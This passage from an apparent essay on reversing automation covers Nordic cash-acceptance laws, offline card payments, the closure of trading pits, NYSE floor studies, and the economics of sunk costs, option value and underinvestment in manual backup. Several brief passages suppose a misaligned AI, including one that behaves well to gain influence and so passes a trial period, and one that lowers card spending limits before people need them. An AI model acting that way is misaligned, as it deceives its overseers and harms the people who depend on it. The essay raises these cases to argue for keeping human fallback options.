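A 2026 Swedish government bill describes cash as a chain. The central bank issues notes and coins, and companies store them in depots, count them and drive them to cash machines. People withdraw notes and spend them in shops, which need small change for their tills and somewhere to deposit their takings. A shop that can't deposit its takings will eventually refuse cash, and people stop withdrawing notes they can't spend.

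Much of the cost of handling cash doesn't depend on the number of payments. A security van costs about the same to run half empty as full. If the chain's fixed costs were 1 billion kronor a year, they would come to 1 krona per payment if people made a billion cash payments, and 10 kronor if they made only 100 million. As the cost per payment rises, shops and banks have more reason to give up cash, which reduces its use further.

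The total cost is the same in both cases, though, at 100 kronor per person per year in a country of 10 million. Cash has become ten times as expensive as a way to pay, but no more expensive as insurance against a failure of the card system. It is hard to find anyone to fund it, since the few remaining users probably won't, and private firms have little reason to pay for a fallback that mostly helps others.

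### Sweden's duty to accept cash

In September 2025, 5 percent of Swedes had used cash for their latest purchase in a shop, down from 10 percent in 2023 and 40 percent fifteen years earlier, according to the *Payments Report 2026* (2026) from the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank. The Riksbank concludes that cash is still important for emergencies and for people who can't pay digitally.

Svensk Handel's *Acceptans av kontanter som betalmedel* (2026), a trade-association survey of 300 retailers, found in April 2026 that 95 percent of grocers accepted cash, the same share as in 2020. Among other retailers, the share had fallen from 88 to 75 percent. The Riksbank found that small businesses that have stopped taking cash mainly cite the security risk, followed by the time cash takes and the difficulty of depositing their takings.

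The supply of cash is weaker than its acceptance. In 2025 Bankomat, a cash-machine company owned by the large banks, took over deliveries to its machines from the security firm Loomis. The change went badly, and between May and September up to 30 percent of Bankomat's machines were out of service at times. Some counties had only one or a few working machines. The banks still met their legal target, which allows at most 0.3 percent of the population to live more than 25 kilometres from a place to withdraw cash.

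The national target was met largely because ICA supermarkets count as places to withdraw cash, according to the county board that monitors payment services. These shops made up about 41 percent of all such places in December 2025. They count toward the target even though they serve only customers of two banks, and only when there is enough money in the till.

Until 2026, Swedish shops could generally refuse cash, even though it is legal tender, because they were free to choose their terms of sale (Riksbank, *Can shops refuse to accept cash?*). Since 1 July 2026, food shops and pharmacies have had to accept it at staffed checkouts under the *Lag om skyldighet för livsmedelsbutiker och apotek att ta emot kontant betalning* (Svensk författningssamling, 2026). The act covers payments of up to a tenth of an official index amount, or about 5,900 kronor in 2026, with no more than 25 coins. A shop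 is exempt if taking cash would make it unsafe or so expensive to run that it would have to close. Shops can also refuse a single payment for an acceptable reason.

The Council on Legislation, which reviews Swedish bills, called the act unnecessary because nearly all the shops already complied, and ineffective because no authority would supervise them and customers would gain no right they could enforce. The government replied that waiting until acceptance of cash had fallen would probably mean larger changes and higher costs for the shops. The government is probably right about the timing, but the Council has a point about enforcement.

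Under the act, a supermarket that replaces all its staffed checkouts with self-scanning no longer has to take cash. California's rule on override systems has the same flaw, since a company can escape either duty by automating further.

Large banks also have a new duty to provide places where consumers can deposit cash, and services that help businesses get change and deposit takings, according to the Riksdag's *The possibility to use cash to be improved (FiU39)*. In June 2026 the Riksbank (2026) adopted rules on which companies must warn it before they end a cash business, and when they must do so. The warning could give the authorities time to find a replacement before a depot or a transport firm closes.

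Parliament adopted less than an earlier inquiry had proposed. The inquiry also wanted people to be able to pay public charges in cash, including fees for health care and passports, according to the Riksbank's *Payments Report 2025* (2025). Parliament has asked the government to look into that. The Riksbank also wanted to include staffed petrol stations, since fuel matters in a crisis and the major chains already take cash.

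### Norway's smaller but stable use of cash

In Norway, cash fell from 11 percent of payments in shops in 2017 to 3 percent in 2020 and was still at 3 percent in 2026, according to survey figures from Norges Bank (2026), the central bank. Cash use can therefore settle at a low level instead of falling to zero.

Even so, cash services have kept shrinking. The number of Norway's cash machines fell from 1,129 to 1,028 in 2025, and only 65 bank branches still handled cash over the counter, according to Norges Bank's *Retail Payment Services 2025*. For the first time, people withdrew cash more often in shops than from machines. But a shop can normally hand out cash only after a card payment or withdrawal goes through its terminal, so people might not be able to get cash there when card systems fail.

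Norwegian merchants used to refuse cash even though the central bank considered this illegal, newsinenglish.no reported. Since October 2024, a clearer law has given consumers the right to pay cash in staffed shops for purchases of up to 20,000 kroner. Banks must also provide adequate cash services, both in normal times and in emergencies. Norges Bank's *Financial infrastructure 2026* (2026) describes the current services as vulnerable and calls for more detailed regulation if banks don't improve them.

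Norges Bank (2026) relies mainly on robust digital systems to keep payments secure and treats cash as a reserve. A year earlier, it called cash the only way to pay if electronic systems fail completely. It has stopped supplying new 1,000-krone notes but can release more in a crisis. Releasing them would help if people suddenly wanted to hold a lot of cash, but it would not keep tills, delivery vans and cash machines in service.

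### The euro area and Britain

Cash is still the most common way to pay in shops in the euro area. In the Netherlands its share is only 17 percent, but the Dutch Payments Association's *Cash accepted at 96% of points of sale* reports that acceptance has stayed at around 95 percent for years.

In June 2023 the European Commission proposed a regulation that would require businesses in principle to accept euro cash and governments to make sure people can get it. In December 2025 the member states agreed on their version for negotiations with the European Parliament.

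Britain instead protects only the supply of cash. A 2023 law lets the financial regulator require large banks to maintain reasonable access to cash, but shops remain free to refuse it. Most British shops still take cash, so this gap has done limited harm so far, but cash machines will be of little use if shops stop accepting cash.

### The Iberian blackout

Shortly after 12:30 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power, and some areas did not get it back until the next morning. In *Keep calm and carry cash* (2025), the European Central Bank economists Faella and Zamora-Pérez examined the effect on payments. Card spending in Spain fell that day by about two fifths in shops and more than half online.

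Cash machines without backup power stopped too, and people queued at the few that worked. Most people could spend only the notes they already had. Some supermarkets stayed open on generators, while many smaller shops closed or served customers who had cash. Nobody records cash purchases one by one, so it is hard to tell how much of the missing card spending moved to cash and how much people postponed.

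In a blackout, the cash people already have at home matters more than the number of cash machines, though people need the machines beforehand to withdraw it. The Riksbank now advises households to keep about 1,000 kronor per adult, roughly a week's spending on food. About eight in ten Swedes say they have some cash at home.

Shops must also be able to sell without their tills. In July 2021 a ransomware attack on a software supplier disabled the tills of the Swedish grocery chain Coop, and most of its roughly 800 shops closed, so even customers with cash couldn't pay. Sweden's new act would not have helped, because it doesn't require shops to have tills that work without the network.

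Staff could add up purchases on paper if they had a price list. If a cashier who normally serves 30 customers an hour needed 6 minutes for each by hand, the shop could serve a third as many people, which might be enough if each bought food for several days. Selling ready-packed bags at round prices would be even quicker.

### Offline card payments

A card payment normally requires the shop's terminal to contact the customer's bank. The Riksbank's *Offline payments* describes how a payment works without that connection:

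1. The customer inserts the card and enters the PIN.
2. The chip on the card approves the purchase itself, up to a set limit.
3. The terminal stores the payment.
4. When the connection returns, the terminal sends the payment on. The shop gets its money, and the bank charges the customer.

Sweden expanded offline card payments for food, medicine and fuel on 1 July 2026. Under the agreement in the Riksbank's *Increased possibilities to make offline card payments in Sweden* (2025), shops should be able to accept at least 2,000 kronor per purchase, with the bank that issued the card bearing the risk. New cards should allow at least a week's essential purchases in total, and terminals should be able to store payments for seven days. Iceland introduced a similar option the same day, with a limit of 50,000 krónur per card, according to RegAlert's *Offline card payments* (2026).

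Offline cards may well provide most of the resilience people want from cash, at a lower cost. The technology already exists, most adults have a card, and there are no notes to transport around the country. Cash also has drawbacks that the fixed-cost example leaves out. Robberies of Swedish banks and security vans have become very rare, partly because many branches have stopped handling cash. Cash is also anonymous, which makes it useful for money laundering. The Riksbank itself wants to limit cash purchases in shops to 10,000 kronor, and an EU-wide limit of €10,000 for payments to businesses takes effect in July 2027. Sweden's financial regulator opposed the duty to accept cash and argued that some people who depend on cash would benefit more from simpler digital tools.

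| What fails | Offline card | Cash at home |
|---|---|---|
| Data link, for a day | Works | Works |
| Power, for a day | Works if the terminal has power | Works if staff can sell without tills |
| The shop's tills | Works if the terminal can run separately | Works if staff can add up by hand |
| The banks' computers, for a month | Runs out after about a week | Runs out after about a week, unless people can get more notes |

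When a data link fails, offline card payment is probably a better fallback than cash, because people don't need to have withdrawn money in advance. However, it requires a physical card and a PIN, so it excludes most people under 18 and anyone who carries only a phone. In Norway, people inserted their card in only 5 percent of terminal payments in 2025, according to Norges Bank, but they still need the PIN for larger contactless payments, so they are unlikely to forget it altogether.

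The last row of the table shows a limit of cash that its supporters tend to overlook. Spent notes pile up in the tills and normally return to households through the banks. According to Regeringen, none of the large Swedish banks that must provide cash services does so in its own branches. If the banks' computers were down for a month, staff could pay out money from a paper list at only a few counters.

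Cash has a clearer advantage if a bank no longer trusts the AI that runs its accounts. A shop that accepts an offline card payment still depends on the bank's computers to receive the money, whereas a cash payment is complete once the shop has the note. Banks can also change an existing card's offline spending limit by sending instructions to its chip. An AI that controlled this process could lower the limits before people needed to pay offline, but it could not alter the notes they already had at home.

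### Acting before cash disappears

Sweden could introduce its duty to accept cash cheaply because nearly all grocers still took it. Suppose a country has 3,000 food shops. If 95 percent accept cash, a new duty affects 150 of them. If only 40 percent do, 1,800 shops need safes, coins for change and a collection service at the same time, and the firms that transport cash have shrunk along with demand.

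Premise 4 of the ratchet argument, that restoring manual operation costs more than any single owner will pay, is stronger for cash than for vans. The owner of a driverless van can fit a steering wheel and use it the next day, but a shop that starts taking cash again gains little until banks, cash transport firms and customers return to using it too.

A second payment system therefore has to carry some everyday payments to remain usable. The Riksbank asks households to use cash regularly so that they can handle it in a crisis. A government could also pay companies to keep depots, vans and machines ready, however few people use them. That would stop rising costs per payment from forcing the companies to close, but shops would still need cashiers who can give change and customers who have notes to spend.

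## The closure of trading pits and floor-based market making

For more than a century, futures exchanges ran on open outcry, in which traders stood in a crowd and made deals by shouting and hand signals. Almost all the pits have since closed. Nobody protected them while they were still widely used, as Sweden did with cash when nearly every grocer still accepted it. An exchange that wanted to reopen a pit would have to persuade many firms to return at once, since traders there need others to trade with.

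### How a pit worked

In Chicago, a trader who wanted to buy held up a hand with the palm facing in, and one who wanted to sell turned the palm out. The fingers gave the price and the number of contracts. An order from a flour mill to buy wheat futures went through roughly these steps:

1. A clerk at the edge of the floor took the order by phone and signalled it to a broker in the pit.
2. The broker shouted a bid that everyone in the pit could hear.
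3. The first trader to accept shouted back, and both wrote down the price, the quantity and the other's name.
4. Clerks compared the two records, and a clearing house guaranteed the deal.

The seller was often a "local", a trader who used their own money and might hold the contracts for only a few minutes. Locals were market makers who stood ready to buy or sell, so the mill didn't have to wait for a farmer who wanted the opposite trade.

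Besides a room, a pit needed traders with capital, clerks, shared signals and rules about whose bid came first. It also helped if the traders knew each other. Battalio, Ellul and Jennings studied what happened when the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) moved a stock to another part of its floor. The specialist, the dealer responsible for the stock, moved with it, but most of the brokers stayed behind. Trading the stock cost more in the days around the move, which suggests that costs had been lower because the brokers and the specialist knew each other. If a pit reopened with traders who were strangers, trading there would probably be expensive at first.

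### The end of the pits in London and Chicago

The London exchange LIFFE dominated trading in futures on German government bonds (Bunds). From November 1990 it competed with the Deutsche Terminbörse (DTB), an electronic exchange in Frankfurt. LIFFE stayed ahead for about seven years, and in October 1997 a large majority of its members still wanted to keep open outcry, according to The CFO's *For crying out loud* (1997).

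By then, trading in Bund futures was already moving from LIFFE to DTB in Frankfurt. LIFFE's share fell from 70 percent in the summer of 1997 to around 30 percent in March 1998 and 19 percent soon afterwards, The Independent reported. That March, DTB took out a full-page newspaper advertisement that began "Sorry Liffe", according to Euromoney's *Sorry Liffe, says DTB*. Mondo Visione dates the end of the contest to July 1998. *Competition between Exchanges*, by Cantillon and Yin, describes how the whole market moved to Frankfurt.

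The market moved so fast because traders go where other traders are. Suppose a trader wants to sell, and each other trader in the pit has a 2 percent chance of wanting to buy at that moment. The seller has a 98 percent chance of finding a buyer among 199 other traders, but only a 17 percent chance among nine. Every firm that leaves gives the remaining ones a reason to follow, and the first ten firms to come back would find the pit nearly useless.

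LIFFE then built its own electronic system and closed its last pits in 2000. The Chicago Board of Trade later adopted that system, according to Euromoney's *Chicago exchanges stand tall once more*. The Bund case is good evidence for premise 2 of the ratchet argument, that competition rewards those who redesign, because LIFFE's members preferred the old way of working and still lost the business.

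The pits in Chicago shrank more slowly. CME Group, which had bought the Board of Trade, closed most of its futures pits in 2015, when open outcry accounted for about 1 percent of its futures volume. It shut the remaining pits in March 2020 because of Covid-19 and reopened one that August, for options on short-term dollar interest rates. In May 2021 it announced that the others would stay closed (CME Group, 2021). It also planned to stop listing the large floor-traded S&P 500 contract and convert open positions into a smaller electronic contract. All its products had continued to trade electronically while the pits were closed.

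### The floors that survive

The London Metal Exchange (LME) still has a ring of red leather benches where traders deal in each metal for five minutes at a time. They may not use mobile phones or trade online during a session, and they must keep one heel against the seat, according to AFP's *Landlines and leather benches* (2025). Brokers behind them relay clients' orders from landlines. At its peak the ring had 22 firms and about 300 people, a trader told AFP. By April 2025 it had eight firms and a few dozen people.

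The London Metal Exchange closed its trading floor, the ring, in March 2020, for the first time since the Second World War, and proposed in January 2021 to make the closure permanent. It dropped the plan that June, according to AgWeb's *LME to Reopen Iconic Trading Floor, But Says Electronic Trading is Future*. Many smaller firms that use the exchange to hedge their metal purchases and sales against price changes had asked to keep the ring, according to the exchange's *Outcomes of Discussion Paper on Market Structure*.

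The London Metal Exchange would reopen its ring only if the returning members represented more than 60 percent of the ring's 2019 volume, according to FX News Group's *LME to reopen the Ring for trading on Sep 6, 2021*. S&P Global reported that the ring needed at least six firms and that the exchange expected nine. If too few turn up, the exchange can fall back on its electronic system to set the day's official prices under its business continuity plan, according to FX News Group's *LME to implement extra measures as Ring reopens for trading*.

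The London Metal Exchange's open-outcry ring has eight firms, and three departures would take it below the minimum number. When Société Générale left in 2024, almost all the others told Reuters that they would stay (*LME open-outcry trade lives on as SocGen quit sparks no rush*, 2024). According to the exchange, the ring was still setting the official prices in 2026. The exchange also charges lower fees for ring trades.

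The ring had already reopened after a much longer closure. It shut when war broke out in 1939, and copper trading resumed only in 1953. No electronic market competed for its traders in those years. Whether people can reopen a manual system may depend less on how long it has been closed than on whether its users have all moved to another one.

The NYSE also still has a floor, and in November 2026 it was issuing daily market updates "direct from the trading floor" (NYSE, 2026). The number of floor brokers fell from about 2,000 a few decades ago to a few hundred before the pandemic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange's Trading Floor* (2020). Their work has also become more automated, and since August 2025 they have used software to enter their special closing orders (Lichoulas, *NYSE Closing Auction*, 2025).

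Exchange rules help keep both floors in business. In London the ring sets the official prices, and in New York floor brokers can enter orders for the closing auction after everyone else's deadline. CME's interest-rate options pit has no such privilege to explain its survival. It probably lasts because traders find it easier to negotiate complicated combinations of options by voice. The same need can lead exchanges to open new floors. BOX, an American options exchange that had been fully electronic, opened one in Chicago in 2017. *Cboe Enhances Trading Floor Visitor Experience* (Traders Magazine, 2026) reports that Cboe, another options exchange, opened a visitor centre at its trading floor in December 2026.

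### New York without its floor

The NYSE closed its floor on 23 March 2020 and partly reopened it on 26 May, while electronic trading continued. About 80 percent of trading was already electronic before the closure, according to the Congressional Research Service. Floor brokers couldn't trade during the closure, but the designated market makers, who must keep trading orderly in the stocks assigned to them, carried on remotely. Researchers could therefore measure what brokers and personal contact had contributed, but not the value of human judgement as a whole.

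Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, compared the change in NYSE stocks with the change in similar stocks on Nasdaq, which had no floor to close. A simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading because markets were in turmoil that spring. They measured the spread (the gap between the best buying and selling prices) and pricing errors (temporary departures from a stock's underlying value).

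Both measures got worse for the NYSE stocks relative to the Nasdaq stocks. Pricing errors rose by 2 to 6 percent, according to the University at Buffalo (2023), where Roesch works. If the typical error on a $50 share was 5 cents, a 6 percent increase would add 0.3 cents, which is tiny for one share but could add up over billions of shares. In an early version of the study, quoted in Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?*, the effects were strongest around the opening and closing auctions. Brogaard and colleagues also compared two partial reopenings and concluded that people on the floor pass on useful information that algorithms lack.

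In *Vestigial Tails?*, Hu and Murphy (2020) studied the closing auction during the same weeks and found that most of their measures improved. The auction sets one price for all orders at 4 pm, and the exchange publishes a provisional price beforehand. Ordinary traders had to submit their orders by 3:50, but floor brokers could change theirs until seconds before the close.

| Closing auction, measured relative to Nasdaq | Effect of closing the floor |
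|---|---|
| Share of final volume already matched at 3:55 | Up from 56% to 84% |
| Gap between provisional and final price | Down by about 1.06 percentage points, or 31% |
| Unmatched orders relative to matched volume | Down by 6 percentage points |

On a $50 share, the provisional price came about 53 cents closer to the final one. All these gains disappeared when the floor reopened.

The two results are compatible. Brogaard and colleagues mainly measured the cost and accuracy of trading, while Hu and Murphy found their largest effects in how well the provisional figures predict the auction's result. Those figures were bound to improve when nobody could send late orders. The NYSE could presumably get the same benefit by keeping the brokers but ending their privilege, so the improvement is weak evidence against having people on the floor.

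Other evidence on the auctions is mixed. Jegadeesh and Wu (2022), in *Closing auctions*, found that the NYSE's auction has more depth than Nasdaq's, so it can absorb larger orders before the price moves. The exchanges' own research deserves more caution. The NYSE reported results that favoured its floor, but its study compared a market crash with the rebound that followed. Nasdaq's chief economist, Mackintosh (2020), in *Are Designated Market Makers Better in Stressed Markets?*, argued against the NYSE's claims for its market makers.

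Floor brokers regained business quickly after the reopening. On the first day, with a quarter of the brokers back, their special orders made up 19.1 percent of the closing auction, compared with an average of 32.9 percent, according to Kolchin's *The NYSE Trading Floor Reopened*. The brokers still had their employers, clients and privilege after two months away, whereas traders from the Bund pit had none of these to return to once the whole market had moved.

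### Why few people miss the pits

The economist Thierry Foucault told AFP that electronic trading lets more people trade with each other and lowers the cost of intermediaries. But floor trading was sometimes cheaper. *Automated Versus Floor Trading* (2000) found that trades cost more on the automated Paris exchange than on the New York floor. Hendershott and Moulton's *The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market* found that trades became faster but more expensive when the NYSE greatly expanded electronic trading at the end of 2006. Over the longer run, trading has become much cheaper for ordinary investors, though other reforms contributed, such as pricing shares in cents instead of fractions of a dollar.

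People also kept much of their control over trading when the pits closed. A person at a screen can still decide what to buy, when and at what price, and bond dealers still negotiate by phone. An investment firm that stopped trusting its trading AI could have employees enter orders themselves the same day, though they would trade much less often than the AI did.

In most markets, people can no longer match buyers with sellers. A program called a matching engine does this, usually by ranking orders by price and then by time of arrival. The rules are simple enough for an exchange to test a replacement thoroughly. In this respect, losing the pits is a much smaller problem than depending on a storage grid or a fleet of vans that only an AI can run.

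### When the matching engine stops

Exchanges usually halt trading when their matching engines fail, which prevents bad trades but doesn't help anyone who needs to sell. On 1 October 2020, a hardware fault stopped trading on the Tokyo Stock Exchange for a whole day. The exchange had closed its trading floor in 1999, so it had no floor brokers to take over.

Even an exchange with a staffed floor may be unable to keep trading when its computers fail. On 8 July 2015 a technical problem forced the NYSE to suspend trading from 11:32 am to 3:10 pm. Of the five conditions of operability, the brokers had access, because they were at work on the floor, but lacked actuation, because their trades also went through the exchange's computers.

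Investors could still trade NYSE stocks during the halt because rival electronic exchanges handled much of the trading. Spreads on those stocks rose by 47 percent in the minutes around the halt, from 0.183 to 0.269 percent of the price, according to the SEC (2016), the American securities regulator. On a $10,000 purchase, the gap between the buying and selling price widened from about $18 to $27. That is a modest increase given that the market stayed open, and a second electronic exchange is a better fallback than a pit for almost any ordinary fault.

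If every exchange failed at once, people could handle only a fraction of today's trading. In 1968 investors traded about 13 million NYSE shares on an average day, and brokers' clerks fell so far behind on paperwork that the exchange closed on Wednesdays for months. The NYSE now trades several billion shares a day, and 3 billion would be about 230 times the 1968 average. However, much of today's volume comes from programs trading in and out within seconds, which investors could do without for a week. A manual market would mainly have to serve people who urgently needed cash or protection against a price change.

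Metal traders already have something like this, because LME members can deal with each other by phone at any hour. On 16 March 2026 a fault in the exchange's main matching engine stopped electronic trading for nearly three hours, according to GMT8 Press' *The London Metal Exchange electronic trading resumed after an interruption* (2026). It began shortly before 3 pm, during the ring's scheduled hours. An earlier fault, in January, delayed the electronic market until 2 am, according to SMM's *LMESelect Market to Enter Pre-Open at 01:45 London Time After Trade Pause* (2026). The ring was closed at that hour, so the phone was the only alternative.

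A telephone market is much easier to keep ready than a pit. Firms need paper forms, each other's phone numbers and a few employees who can quote a price, and they can practise in an afternoon. They also need a clearing house that will accept trades recorded on paper. Without one, a firm that sells by phone has to trust the buyer to pay.

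## Sunk costs, specialized assets and why too little backup is kept

Keeping a telephone market ready costs little, but a grocer might have to pay for a second building to let people into a storage grid. Premise 4 of the ratchet argument, that restoring human operation costs more than any single owner will pay, therefore probably does not hold for all automation. Whether it holds in a given case depends on how much of the owner's spending cannot be recovered, and on who bears the loss while nobody can run the system.

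### Money that is already spent

A sunk cost is spending that an owner cannot recover by selling or reusing what it bought. If a grocer pays $100 million for a storage grid that would sell for only $15 million, the other $85 million is sunk. Asset specificity is the share of value an asset loses when its owner puts it to another use. It is 85 percent for this grid and might be 20 percent for an ordinary delivery van, which almost any firm can use.

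Suppose also that the grid brings in $12 million a year after running costs. A warehouse with aisles would cost $60 million to build and bring in $9 million a year. The grocer has to earn 10 percent a year on any money it ties up.

| Yearly profit after the cost of money | Grid | Warehouse with aisles |
|---|---|---|
| Grocer that owns neither | 12 − 10 = $2 million | 9 − 6 = $3 million |
| Grocer that already owns the grid | 12 − 1.5 = $10.5 million | 9 − 6 = $3 million |

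A grocer that owns neither should build the warehouse, but one that already has the grid should keep it, because the grid now ties up only the $15 million it would sell for. Switching would cost that grocer $7.5 million a year.

The sunk-cost fallacy is the mistake of treating money already spent as a reason to carry on. If the grid's income fell to $1 million a year, its owner would gain by switching. An owner who refused because the grid had cost $100 million would be making this mistake. People do make it in practice. In an experiment that the psychologists Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer reported in 1985, randomly chosen buyers of theatre season tickets got a discount. Those who had paid full price went to more plays over the following months.

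Managers may cling in much the same way to automation they have championed, and a new chief executive could correct that. But the $7.5 million in the table doesn't come from faulty reasoning, so even a perfectly rational owner will keep a grid that it would not build again.

### What a vendor can charge afterwards

The economist Oliver Williamson pointed out that a buyer can often choose among many suppliers before signing a contract but has few alternatives once it has bought equipment that fits only one of them. In 1978 Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian illustrated the danger, which economists call hold-up, with a printing press. A publisher pays the owner of the press $5,500 a day, and the next-best customer would pay $3,500. Once the press is in place, the publisher can cut its payment by almost $2,000, and the owner will still earn more by accepting than by switching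 to the other customer.

A grocer whose grid works with only one vendor's AI is in the same position as the press owner. The vendor can raise its price by up to $7.5 million a year before the grocer gains by leaving. Firms usually protect themselves by signing a long contract or buying the other company. A long contract holds the price down, but it may also oblige the grocer to keep paying for an AI it no longer wants.

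If the grocer withdrew the AI on a suspicion, it would give up the same $7.5 million a year. Early evidence that an AI is misaligned may be ambiguous, and an owner with that much to lose will want more evidence than one who could switch at no cost. Specialized equipment can therefore delay a withdrawal that the owner could easily afford.

### Equipment that sets like clay

Economists call capital "putty-clay" if its owner can choose any mix of labour and machines before building but can hardly change the mix afterwards. The Norwegian economist Leif Johansen developed a growth model with such capital in 1959. A warehouse designer might choose between 200 people with trolleys and 20 people with a grid. Once the grid is standing, there is nowhere for the other 180 people to walk, so hiring them achieves almost nothing.

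A rise in wages therefore affects the design of new warehouses much more than the running of existing ones. The same would be true of a loss of trust in AI. Designers could immediately start including aisles in new warehouses again, but existing grids would remain until their owners replaced them.

A rule that all new equipment must allow manual operation could take a long time to cover most equipment. The American supermarket chain Kroger writes off the equipment in its distribution and fulfilment centres over 3 to 15 years and its buildings over 10 to 40. If firms replace one fifteenth of their equipment each year, the rule would cover only a fifth of it after three years. Some equipment lasts much longer than its accounting life, as the line shafts in a few old factories did.

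Some removals of manual control are easier to reverse than others. An insurer can put a human approval step back into its software whenever it has the staff. Designers can also plan for manual control to be added later, for example by building mounting points for a steering column into a driverless vehicle. This adds a little to the cost of every vehicle but makes a later conversion much cheaper.

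### The value of waiting a year

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is biased towards irreversible decisions, such as developing a natural area, because it leaves out what people might learn by waiting. The value of keeping a choice open until more is known is called option value. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck extended the idea to business investment in a 1994 book.

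Suppose a company can save $10 million by leaving the manual controls out of a new fleet. It has a 10 percent chance of having to withdraw the AI within a year, in which case the missing controls will cost it $60 million. It can also keep the controls for a year and then decide, which means giving up $1 million of the saving.

| | AI proves sound (90%) | AI has to go (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
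| Leave the controls out now | +$10 million | −$50 million | +$4 million |
| Wait a year, then decide | +$9 million | 0 | +$8.1 million |

Leaving the controls out now looks worthwhile, with an expected value of $4 million (10 − 0.1 × 60). Waiting is worth about twice as much, $8.1 million (0.9 × 9), because the company then removes the controls only if the AI has proved sound. The option value is the difference, $4.1 million.

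Waiting remains the better choice even if the numbers change quite a lot. If *p* is the chance that the AI has to go, leaving the controls out now yields 10 − 60*p*, and waiting yields 9(1 − *p*). Waiting is better whenever *p* is above 1/51, or about 2 percent. Immediate removal passes a simple cost-benefit test whenever *p* is below 17 percent, so a company that relies on this test will remove controls too early if *p* is between 2 and 17 percent.

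If a rival would take customers during the year, waiting might cost much more than $1 million, and above about $5.6 million it is no longer worthwhile. The same theory also predicts that firms will hesitate before committing to specialized equipment, so irreversibility slows both the initial redesign and its later reversal.

Waiting also helps only if the company learns something during the year. Christiano worries about AI systems that behave well as long as this gains them influence, and such a system might pass a trial year. Suppose the trial detects a share *q* of the bad AIs, and the rest cost the company $60 million later. Waiting is then worth 3 + 5.1*q* million dollars. If *q* is zero, that is $3 million, which is worse than removing the controls at once. If the trial catches half of the bad AIs, it is $5.55 million. Waiting is the better choice if the trial catches more than about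 a fifth of them, so even a rather poor test justifies a year's delay in this example.

The company's best choice can change if it bears only part of the loss. If customers bear $45 million of the $60 million loss, removing the controls now is worth 10 − 0.1 × 15 = $8.5 million to the company, more than the $8.1 million from waiting, so it would be rational to remove them at once.

### Backup that benefits other people

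Suppose a manual backup for a food warehouse costs $2 million a year and the chance of needing it is 1 percent a year. Without it, an emergency would cost the owner $100 million. The backup is worth 1 percent of $100 million, or $1 million a year, to the owner. This is half of what it costs, so the owner won't buy it.

Shops left without stock and customers left without food also bear losses. If the total loss, including the owner's, is $400 million, the backup is worth $4 million a year to society, twice what it costs. The owner saves $1 million a year by going without it but exposes other people to an expected loss of $3 million a year.

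The customers could in principle pay for the backup. If 300 shops would each lose $1 million in an emergency, each would gain by contributing up to $10,000 a year, and a combined $1 million a year would be enough. But each shop does best if only the others pay. A government could instead subsidize the backup with slightly more than $1 million a year, or make the owner liable for the whole loss. But a company worth $150 million can't lose more than that, so even with full liability the backup would be worth only $1.5 million a year to it.

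An owner might also hope to profit from the emergency by raising its prices while its rivals were shut. It would just break even on the backup if the expected extra profit were $100 million. Laws against price gouging would protect customers during the emergency, but they would weaken this reason to prepare for one.

All of this depends heavily on the 1 percent chance that the firm has to withdraw its AI, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that chance. An owner who put it above 2 percent would pay for the backup without help. The cost of the backup matters just as much. A weekly printout of all orders, like the one at Norsk Hydro's plant in Lichtervelde, might cost $5,000 a year. If it prevented a tenth of the owner's loss, it would be worth the money at any chance of withdrawal above 1 in 2,000. Premise 4 is therefore much weaker for cheap preparations than for a second set of equipment.

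### Do firms keep too little in reserve?

In most recent models of supply chains, firms are less prepared for disruptions than would be best for society. Ferrari and Pesaresi (2025), in *Specialization, Complexity, and Resilience in Supply Chains*, examine how closely suppliers should tailor their products. A specialized part is worth more to the customers it fits, but it fits fewer customers. A manufacturer that relies on specialized parts takes longer to replace a failed supplier.

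The main example is an electric car. If the maker can't find a battery that fits, it builds no cars, and the suppliers of tyres and cameras lose sales as well. The battery supplier ignores those losses when it decides how far to specialize. In the model, suppliers therefore specialize too much, which makes production more efficient in normal times but recovery too slow. Manufacturers can't eliminate the problem by holding stocks, using several suppliers or making some parts themselves.

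An AI tailored to one warehouse is a specialized input in this sense. If the owner has to remove it and no other program fits, the grid, the vans and the staff stand idle. Ferrari and Pesaresi find that compatibility standards generally help. A standard set of commands for storage robots would let an owner replace one program with another and reduce the vendor's power to raise its price. Such a standard might do more for reversibility than manual controls, if a trustworthy second program exists.

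Market power is another reason for underinvestment. Capponi, Du and Stiglitz (2024), in *Are Supply Networks Efficiently Resilient?*, model suppliers that must choose their capacity before they know how much customers will need. A supplier with too little capacity can charge more during a shortage, so it doesn't bear the full cost of being unprepared. Suppliers in the model build too little capacity even if large disasters never happen. According to *Uncertainty of Supply Chains* (2024), studies of the whole economy reach a similar result, because a firm that reduces a risk for everyone isn't paid for doing so.

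*Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (2020) compares firms that decide separately how much to invest in reliability with a planner who decides for all of them. The planner never chooses a fragile network, but the separate firms often end up in one. Competition gives firms a reason to invest too much, because a more reliable firm can take a larger share of the market. In fragile networks, however, firms still invest too little, and subsidizing reliability may leave the network fragile.

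In two other models, the result doesn't always hold. In Grossman, Helpman and Sabal (2023), *Resilience in Vertical Supply Chains*, a firm's spending on resilience benefits its direct customers, which is a reason to subsidize that spending. But the ideal policy also subsidizes purchases between firms, which can make resilience so profitable that the government should tax it. Grossman, Helpman and Lhuillier (2023), in *Supply Chain Resilience*, find that firms can invest too much in resilience if customers become more sensitive to price as prices rise.

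None of these models includes manual controls or AI, so they are better evidence for the general mechanism, that firms neglect losses which fall on others, than for any estimate of how much manual backup is missing.

### When everyone has to rebuild at once

An owner planning for a failure that affects only itself can usually count on outside help. Suppose 100 companies have removed their manual controls, restoring them takes 50 skilled fitters a month at each company, and there are 500 fitters. A single company in trouble will have its controls back in a month. If all 100 need them at once, the fitters can serve only ten companies at a time, so the average wait is five and a half months and the last ten companies wait ten months.

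If each month without controls costs a company $10 million, the average loss rises from $10 million to $55 million. An owner that looks only at isolated failures will therefore badly underestimate what a flaw in a widely used AI could cost it. Every company that keeps its controls also shortens the queue for the others, but it gets nothing for doing so. If half of the 100 had kept them, the last company in the queue would wait five months instead of ten.

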